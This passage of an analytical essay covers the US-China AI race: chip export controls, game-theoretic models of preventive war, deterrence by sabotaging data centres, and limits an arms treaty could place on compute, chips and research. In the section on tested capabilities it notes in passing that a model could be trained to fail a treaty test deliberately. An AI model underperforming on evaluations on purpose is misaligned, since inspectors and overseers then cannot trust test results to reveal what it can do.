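| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 4 | 19 to 22 | About 5 times |
| Connection to other chips (terabytes a second) | 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 times |

Nvidia's advantage over Huawei is largest in arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. When a model answers a question, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed is often the limit and Huawei's disadvantage is smaller. Huawei can also make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. But it would need about 20 to match the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia Rubin chip, and it struggles to get enough memory for the chips it already makes.

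Specifications also leave out reliability and software. DeepSeek had planned to release its R2 model in May 2025, and Chinese authorities had urged it to use Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they could not complete a successful training run. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The delay is good evidence that Huawei's and Nvidia's chips were not interchangeable in 2025, but weaker evidence that American controls work, because DeepSeek had Nvidia chips and lost time partly by following its own government's advice.

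### From a ratio of chips to a lag in months

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but the observed lag is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

A simple formula connects these numbers. Suppose that each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds the same number of months to the lag. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and a ratio of 16 produces a lag of 13 months, then

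lag = 13 × log R / log 16

or 3.25 months per doubling. Quadrupling China's chips would undo two of the four doublings and reduce the lag to six and a half months, exactly as the institute's comparison implies. The table applies the formula to other cases, assuming that the ratio of 16 includes rented chips.

| Chinese access to chips | Ratio | Lag without distillation (months) | Lag with distillation (months) |
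|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as many | 4 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Twice as many | 8 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| As in 2026 | 16 | 13 | 6.5 |
| No rented chips abroad | 21 | 14.2 | 7.7 |
| No American chips at all | 48 | 18.2 | 11.7 |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. A lag of zero, for example, is unrealistic because copying takes time however many chips a follower has. But the table suggests that losing every rented chip would add only about a month to the national lag, since rentals are under a quarter of the total, while losing distillation would add much more.

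The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware suggested in November 2026 is plausible on these numbers. It would follow if China lost its rented chips and distillation became equivalent to having three times as many chips instead of four. But nobody measured that lag. Tom's Hardware started from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and supposed that safeguards against distillation could stretch this to nine, without explaining how it arrived at the number. It did cite a large gap on the Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates that index, and some of the added tests put Chinese models slightly further behind.

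The November rule cannot have caused a gap that already existed that month, because developers had trained the models before the rule took effect.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that the model was behind schedule, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Since the model was already late before the rule could have had much effect, only the additional delay would be evidence about the effect of restricting rented chips. Safeguards against distillation account for part of the original delay.

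Moonshot is more exposed. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, usually six months apart. Internally, it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until mid-2027. The Information reported that the company had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot is looking for computing capacity in Europe, but the new licensing rule applies there too.

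Longer intervals between releases increase a developer's average lag even if each new model is as competitive as the last. Suppose a company's flagship is six months behind the frontier at release. With a release every six months, the company's lag grows from six months to 12 before the next flagship resets it, and averages nine. With a release every 12 months, it grows from six to 18 and averages 12. Smaller updates in between reduce the effect. The increase would be even smaller for China as a whole, because another company may release a strong model in the meantime.

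Rental prices give an early sign that Chinese demand has fallen. An hour on an Nvidia B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October and 7 per cent less a few weeks later, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Prices had already started to fall in October, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. Asian data centres are trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers. If the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is 16 to 1, renting every chip that Chinese companies had rented abroad would raise the American total by only about 1.5 per cent. The rule can therefore widen the ratio mainly by reducing China's computing power.

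### Have the controls failed?

Critics point out that the gap has shrunk while the controls have been in force. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that in late 2022 some experts put the American lead at three years or more. By July 2026, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, it seemed to be a matter of weeks. Neither figure is a careful measurement, and the July impression did not last. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Intelligence Index soon after its release to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But the lag on the ECI has not grown since the GPT-4 period, which counts against the expectation that controls would make the lead compound.

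Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips, and a company with plenty of chips has less reason to try. But American developers can also use the methods DeepSeek publishes, so not all of these gains help China close the gap.

The strongest argument against the controls is that they could help Huawei in the long run. Keeping Nvidia's best products out of China gives Huawei a large market and Chinese programmers a reason to write software for its chips. DeepSeek is already moving its code from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. Kyle Chan told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, but that the change could leave China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would profit from more sales, concludes that America should sell China more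 chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200, which suggests that more sales would not end its efforts to become self-sufficient.

Defenders of the controls reply that China's lag would have been smaller without them. If the United States had never restricted sales and China had twice as many chips, the formula above would put it about three months behind instead of six and a half. They can also argue that the controls have never had a fair test, because Chinese developers kept using American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally export to China. His claim comes from a social media post described in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to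 AI chips*, and it needs confirmation. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

This reply is reasonable, but it is compatible with almost any result, because its supporters could take a long lag as evidence that the controls work and a short one as evidence that they leak. Measuring the national lag will not settle the matter soon either, because losing rented chips might add a month or so, while the lags behind individual American models since 2024 have ranged from about four months to more than nine.

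Comparing Chinese companies is more promising. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If scarce chips are holding China back, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek and Zhipu after the February deadline. But Anthropic accuses Moonshot and Alibaba of some of the largest distillation campaigns, so better safeguards against distillation could produce the same pattern. Scarce chips should mainly delay flagships, while better safeguards should also delay smaller updates, so seeing which kinds of model arrive late would help to separate the two causes.

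Chan thinks the real benchmark will be the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can, and China can make enough of them, American controls will lose much of their effect. If they cannot, a Chinese developer that loses its foreign chips will have trouble training larger models even if it knows exactly how its American rivals built theirs.

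## Do short leads make preventive war and coercion less likely?

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its position to get worse. Huntington hoped that qualitative arms races would discourage such wars, since a state that loses one round can hope to win the next. A short lead may still tempt the state that holds it to attack or make threats before the lead ends. The United States uses export controls to make its lead in AI last longer, but a longer lead could also give China more reason to act before the gap becomes too wide.

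### Why a declining state might fight now

War is destructive, so two states should normally both do better by agreeing to roughly the division that a war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. They may have secret information about their own strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. Preventive war comes from the second problem. A rising state can offer its rival generous terms today, but the rival knows that nothing will stop the rising state from demanding more once it is stronger.

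In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the benefits of controlling a territory. The rising state proposes a division each time, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. Let q be the declining state's chance of winning now, q′ its chance from the next period onwards, and c its cost of fighting. The discount factor d is the value today of a benefit of 1 next period. Receiving 1 in every period for ever is therefore worth 1/(1 − d), and fighting now is worth

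q/(1 − d) − c

If the declining state waits, the most it can get in the current period is the whole 1. After that, the rising state will offer it only as much as it could get by fighting with its reduced chances. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d × (q′/(1 − d) − c)

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

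q − dq′ > (1 − d) + (1 − d)²c

If q is 0.5, d is 0.9 and c is 1, the right-hand side is 0.11. If the state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.23 and it fights. If it expects a fall to only 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.095 and it accepts its decline. It fights only if it expects its chance to fall below about 0.43.

The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. With a 0.3 chance of winning a war, it would get a share of 0.2 in each period, compared with 0.4 if its chance had stayed at 0.5. The rival would gain the difference by coercion, without fighting, because both sides know how a war would probably go. Fearon sees something similar in July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. He thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the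 war by itself.

The result in this example depends on who gains from avoiding war. In Fearon's model, the rising state keeps everything saved by avoiding a later war. If fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1 and the declining state could claim the whole saving, it would do better to wait even if its chance of winning were about to fall to 0.3.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states a more general condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together save by not fighting. In one version, war destroys a fraction w of everything at stake, and both states care almost as much about the future as about the present. The declining state then fights if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than

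w/(1 − w)

If war would destroy 10 per cent of what is at stake, a drop of just over 11 percentage points is enough. At 30 per cent, the drop has to be about 43 points, and at half or more, no drop is large enough. Nuclear weapons are therefore a strong reason to expect restraint. But the calculation assumes that the worst peace would leave the declining state with nothing. A government that expects a stronger rival to destroy it might fight even if war would destroy almost everything at stake.

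### Temporary weakness and closing windows

These examples treat the shift in power as permanent, but leads in AI have so far been short. Suppose instead that a laggard's chance of winning falls to 0.3 for one period and then returns to 0.5. The stronger state can demand everything during that period, and the laggard will accept this because its terms will improve afterwards. The table compares this case with the earlier ones and adds a leader that is about to lose its lead. Each row is from the perspective of the state whose chances are about to fall, with d at 0.9 and c at 1.

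| Situation | Chance of winning now | Next period | Afterwards | Value of war now | Most that peace is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large permanent fall | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Small permanent fall | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.15 |
| Large fall for one period | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.24 |
| Leader losing its edge | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.6 |

The laggard that expects to recover after one period waits, but it would fight if the same fall were permanent. It would also fight if the weakness lasted two periods, because peace would then be worth only 3.9. The leader in the last row prefers war because its advantage is worth more now than it will be later. If it could still dictate terms after its rival caught up, peace would be worth 6.4 and it would wait too.

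The last two rows can describe the same rivalry one period apart. A laggard that waits for its temporary weakness to pass gives the leader a period to attack. Short leads therefore reduce one motive for war and strengthen another. Which effect is larger depends on how much a leader could gain in the time it has.

Leaders have not always used such windows. Huntington notes that a small but articulate group of Americans wanted preventive action before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Two cases prove little, but America's four-year nuclear monopoly was a far bigger opportunity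 than any AI company or country has had.

A leader with a brief advantage may try coercion instead. Its best strategy would be to demand something the other side cannot easily take back later, such as strategic territory, but those are also the demands the target has most reason to refuse. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to the Winter War. A temporary lead in AI is similarly more useful for winning a lasting concession than a promise, which the other side can break once it has caught up.

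### Is a change of leader the most dangerous moment?

Huntington thought war generally becomes more likely just before military superiority passes from one side to the other. The state about to lose superiority may attack to prevent the change. Or it may let the change happen and then rearm in a panic, which gives the other state a reason to fight before its gains disappear.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who built up the German navy before the First World War, used the term "danger zone" for the years when his fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. Some influential people in Britain talked of destroying it in a surprise attack, but the government never seriously considered it. Huntington thinks Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 was partly preventive, because an American shipbuilding programme was about to end Japan's naval superiority in the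 western Pacific.

This rule is hard to reconcile with Huntington's optimism about qualitative races, in which he expects superiority to change hands repeatedly. Fearon's model offers a way to do so, because a change of leader should cause war only if it is large and likely to last. France's brief lead in ironclads, for example, ended without a war. Huntington quotes a British historian who says that hardly anyone in Britain or France remembers the episode.

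An editor's note in the 1987 reprint of Huntington's article gives weak support for his view that the opening phase of an arms race is the most dangerous. Of his thirteen races, five ended in war after an average of about five years, and five petered out after about 20. The five that ended in war were mainly quantitative. But four of those five ended in the Second World War, so they are hardly independent evidence.

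The main objection to Huntington's optimism is that invention can make each side fear a breakthrough by the other that would disarm it. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, modelled a missile war between two nuclear powers and found that a qualitative race could make a crisis less stable. They concluded that the American and Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely and protected both sides against improvements in weapons. If a new weapon can destroy 95 per cent of an enemy's missiles, a country with 40 missiles has two left to retaliate with, while one with 1,000 has 50. This is almost the reverse of Huntington's view, since it makes large numbers the source of safety. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, replied that their results depended on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch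 or be deterred from a nuclear attack, and about what a nuclear war would be like.

Fear of a disarming blow can cause war even if neither side is in long-term decline. Suppose a state's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if its rival does. If it negotiates, it gives its rival the chance to strike first. Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power. In Fearon's one-period version, no peaceful division is safe if the difference between the two chances, here 0.4, is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war as a share of what is at stake. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. He points out that European leaders believed strongly in striking first in 1914, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. More often, a first-strike advantage reduces the room for compromise in a crisis that has another cause.

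### What can a lead of months achieve?

A later paper, *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), models how much a state could gain by building weapons before its rival can respond. Each state can build one weapon per period, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. If m is 1.5, both states stop at three weapons, because secretly building a fourth would give a state an advantage of only 1.33 to 1. If a state could build two weapons before its rival noticed, three each would not be safe, since five against three is enough to win, and both would have to continue to five. The value of a short lead therefore depends on how quickly the leader can exploit it and how large a force it has to overcome.

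An AI developer can copy a finished model almost at once, but a state would still have to manufacture most of the weapons such a model might design. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make a perfect missile defence possible, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. It also reports Fearon's argument, in an essay for RAND, that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) had devised them. Other analysts think spying would make any advantage short-lived.

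The most ambitious goal would be a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all forms of power indefinitely. To achieve it, a state would have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it could tolerate. If the target has nuclear weapons, that means finding or stopping nearly all of them, and even one that got through could destroy a city. Patell and Guest rightly say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible. Six months of ordinary progress looks much too short to create one, although six months of rapidly accelerating research might be enough.

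Hacking is a better example of what a few months can achieve, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview could look for weaknesses in their own systems and fix them before open-weight models, which have recently been four to seven months behind in hacking, could find the same ones.

Suppose defenders can repair half their remaining weaknesses every two months and add no new ones. A quarter would be left after four months and an eighth after six, so even two extra months would halve the number that a later attacker could use. Real progress would be slower for equipment that is hard to update, such as old industrial machinery, and a head start doesn't help an organisation that lacks access or staff. But a repair stays useful after the lead has gone. An attacker gets less lasting benefit from the same months, because using a weakness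 risks revealing it to the victim, who can then repair it.

The same model can also look for weaknesses in a rival's systems, and the rival may not be able to tell whether the leader is using it for defense or offense. Even purely defensive work can alarm a rival that was relying on its ability to get into the leader's systems.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a theory of deterrence based on sabotage. They argue that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning an advantage large enough to overturn the nuclear balance. Because each side could expect this, neither would try to gain one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

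Their escalation ladder begins with spying on developers. A state could then covertly damage training data or make a training run produce a disappointing model, as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply come next, followed by physical attacks on the building. The final step is large-scale attacks and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

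Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be hard to stop, because above-ground data centres cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build, giving rivals time to interfere. To keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war, they want governments to make clear to each other how they would escalate and to place data centres far from cities. States could also agree to inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and could promise not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to buy time for such arrangements, not to last for decades.

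*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and also says it may be the default, but allows for two outcomes. Countries might restrain their own projects for fear of sabotage, or they might carry out their threats and escalate.

Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and a RAND study by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. For an attack to make sense, a government would need to expect a large shift in power, notice it in time, and believe that it could stop the shift without unacceptable losses. Each condition is hard to meet, so the low estimates are easier to defend for leads like today's.

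Timing is a particular problem for MAIM. The launch of a weapon is an obvious trigger for nuclear retaliation, but AI developers automate their research gradually and keep their strongest models private. A rival would have to decide which training run was a bid for monopoly and which was for the next product. Destroying a data centre might also achieve little if the developer had copied the model's weights elsewhere and could rent other chips. Because sabotage only delays a project, a government might have to repeat the attack, with a greater risk of retaliation each time.

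Short leads affect this form of deterrence in both directions. A follower that expects to catch up in six months has little reason to risk a war by attacking a data centre. But the leader in hacking can use its head start to secure its own laboratories, after which rivals may have to choose between doing nothing and using missiles. Protecting model weights from theft would thus remove rivals' least violent options.

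Fear of domination is also only one motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act if they think a rival might lose control of its AI. A short lead doesn't remove this motive, because a state that expects to catch up within months could still want to stop a project that it thinks might kill its citizens.

### What rivals believe about a decisive lead

A laggard rarely knows whether its weakness will be temporary. In the earlier example, peace was worth 4.24 if a fall to 0.3 lasted one period and 2.8 if it was permanent, while war was worth 4. If both states will learn whether the fall is permanent as soon as it happens, the laggard does better to fight now when it thinks the probability of a permanent fall is greater than about 17 per cent. This threshold rises to about 38 per cent if the cost of war is 3 instead of 1, and at a cost of 4 or more the laggard never fights.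 So even if past leads have been short, a modest probability that the next will be permanent can be enough to make fighting worthwhile, unless war would be very destructive.

Governments' expectations about whether AI-driven research will make leads compound therefore matter for peace even before anyone knows the answer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of an attack before any state develops it. That conclusion depends on governments expecting a sudden and lasting shift in power, and the history of AI leads gives them little reason to expect one. The argument would be more convincing if the gap between the leading countries were growing every year.

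Secrecy makes such beliefs harder to correct. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan could not have convinced Russia of its strength without revealing plans that depended on surprise. A government with a powerful hacking model would face the same difficulty, because demonstrating the model's abilities would help its rivals prepare. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each think they were ahead. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike might make them quicker to attack in a crisis.

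A leader could try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. For instance, it could make public promises that would damage its reputation if it broke them. The weakness of such promises is that the gains from a decisive advantage might far outweigh the damage to its reputation. The government that made the promises might also lose office, or change its mind once it had more power. But rivals who expect the advantage to be temporary need to trust the promises only until they catch up, which makes reassurance much easier.

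Fearon notes that a rising state can also solve the problem by giving up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to attack. Published research, open-weight models and distillation have had a partly similar effect in AI, mostly without the consent of those in the lead. Chinese leaders do not have to rely on an American promise to share the benefits of a new method if their own developers can reproduce it within months. If the United States closed those channels and successfully restricted chips, it would lengthen its lead but would also need to make its promises more credible.

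## What can an arms agreement limit when the frontier keeps moving?

Rivals are more likely to trust promises they can check, so most arms agreements limit things that inspectors can count, such as ships or missiles. New technology can undermine these limits by making the counted thing less important or by letting a state get more power out of the number it may keep. An agreement on AI would face this problem quickly, because the best models and the methods for building them change within months.

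### Battleships, missile launchers and fast computers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each signatory's total battleship tonnage, in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. A new battleship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories scrapped dozens of large ships to comply. But the treaty limited cruisers only in size, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and did not limit their number. The navies soon competed to build cruisers up to those limits, and had to negotiate again in London in 1930.

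SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but not the number of warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads, while earlier Minuteman missiles carried one, so a country could add warheads without adding launchers. The negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because each side could count the other's silos in satellite photographs but could not see how many warheads a missile held.

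American export rules for computers had a different weakness. In the 1990s sellers needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, so the government kept raising it. It announced a limit of 28 billion operations a second in August 2000, 85 billion in January 2001 and 190 billion in January 2002, almost a sevenfold rise in 17 months. Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several slower machines together.

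A safety limit on the compute used to train AI would have to fall over time, because developers learn to build equally capable models with less. Export officials, by contrast, raised their threshold because fast computers had become too common to control.

### Training compute

Most proposals start with training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and inspectors can check the estimate against the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

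The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has proposed a far stricter limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

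Suppose that a capability first takes C₀ FLOP to reach and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same capability takes

C₀ / gᵗ

The table starts from a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and applies three of the published efficiency estimates. The last column shows how long the resulting smaller run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic. The full 10²⁵ FLOP run would take them 20 years.

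| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | Time on 16 H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 4 weeks |

So even at the slowest rate, within a year a developer could stay under a threshold of 10²⁵ and still reach the capability that prompted it. The highest rate partly reflects distillation from stronger models, but a country breaking a treaty could use distillation too.

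Meanwhile, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, because developers also train with more compute. About 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, it forecasts between 45 and 148, up from two. Not all of these models would fall under European law, since developers may offer some only outside Europe.

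Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. But it would be a poor limit on danger. The largest training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year, and at that pace a record-setting run drops out of the covered range after about a year and a half.

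The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The procedure is fast enough to keep up with a threefold annual gain in efficiency. Deciding whether to raise or lower the figure is harder, because raising it would spare developers whose models are no longer unusual, while lowering it would keep the same capabilities covered.

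Developers can get around even a well-chosen limit on training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a developer can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training total. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. To address this, MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of those had open weights, so governments could not realistically stop people from running them.

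### Tested capabilities

A treaty could instead ban models that pass certain tests, such as the British government's simulated attacks on company networks. Better training methods would not weaken this limit, because a model that broke into the simulated networks would be banned however little compute its developer used.

Tests also go out of date as the strongest models outgrow them, which has happened to METR's. Scores can depend heavily on the software around a model, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, so a treaty would have to specify that software. A government could comply using a weak version and then switch to a better one, or train a model to fail the test deliberately.

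The test also comes too late to prevent a violation. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time inspectors find a dangerous ability, the weights exist and someone may have copied them. Compute thresholds and tests therefore work better together, with the thresholds determining which training runs inspectors watch and the test results determining what happens to the resulting model.

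### Chips and data centres

Chips are the closest equivalent to battleships because they are physical objects. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Inspectors inside a declared data centre can cut its power as a last resort. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones and only three firms make the memory they need.

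As the limit on training compute falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Running at half speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about 28 hours, and 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. A country could therefore carry out a banned training run in a building that satellites might miss.

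Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located facilities for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. If governments track new production well, they need to find the hidden chips only once, and these will wear out or become outdated within several years.

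The limit on cluster size also has to fall as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty that similarly left out small clusters would exempt the places where efficiency gains matter most.

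### Research

If better methods cause the erosion, a treaty could try to stop people from developing them. MIRI's draft would ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. It would allow work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a research ban, the chip limits would eventually have to cover home computers. They also worry about sudden advances such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, roughly two years' progress in one step.

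Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers. This might be feasible while frontier research depends on a small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But conferences in the field attract about 70,000 people, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a completely different approach.

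AI models that do research make the problem worse. The draft's plan for monitoring chips assumes that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI development. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Inspectors would therefore have to check whether anyone was training new models and also what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues consider the second task much harder and warn that it could become impossible.

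### The pace of progress

Two governments could also agree to slow down or pause, much as Anthropic's chief executive has urged companies to do. Inspectors cannot observe the pace of progress directly, so a pause relies on the checks already described. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical pause by America and China from 2035 to 2040. Each side would declare its compute, train models only in audited data centres and make its research transparent.

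Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a pause could last. The answer depends on how much time a country has to respond if its rival secretly resumes. In the main example, the follower is six months behind when both stop. If the follower cheated immediately, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, rather than six, because copying had supplied 81 per cent of its progress and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

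Both sides keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research each year at a given level of capability. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. A shorter warning requires more monitoring, and in this example the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the warning falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the 18.9-month pause to 25.5 months, far short of Plan A's five years.

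Gan chose the values to illustrate the argument, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The calculation leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets. But it shows a weakness in any pause that freezes models while letting computing power grow. MIRI's draft would partly address this by allowing the parties to cap annual chip production. If computing power stopped growing, the warning time would no longer shrink for this reason.

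The example also suggests that rough equality, which Huntington found reassuring, can make a pause harder to sustain because rivals have less time to respond to cheating. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and 4.4 months is too little warning for the agreement to hold.

### How MIRI's draft would change its own limits

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect them to change. Under their proposal, a technical body could immediately lower the compute limits or the permitted cluster size if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially include only the United States and China, and both would have to agree.

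This is faster than negotiating a new treaty, but it lets either country veto a lower limit. A government would be most tempted to use that veto when its own developers had found a method that worked just below the current limit. Treaties between great powers rarely work without a veto, so the draft probably cannot avoid the problem, but it could lessen it by having the limit fall automatically unless both countries voted to stop the reduction.

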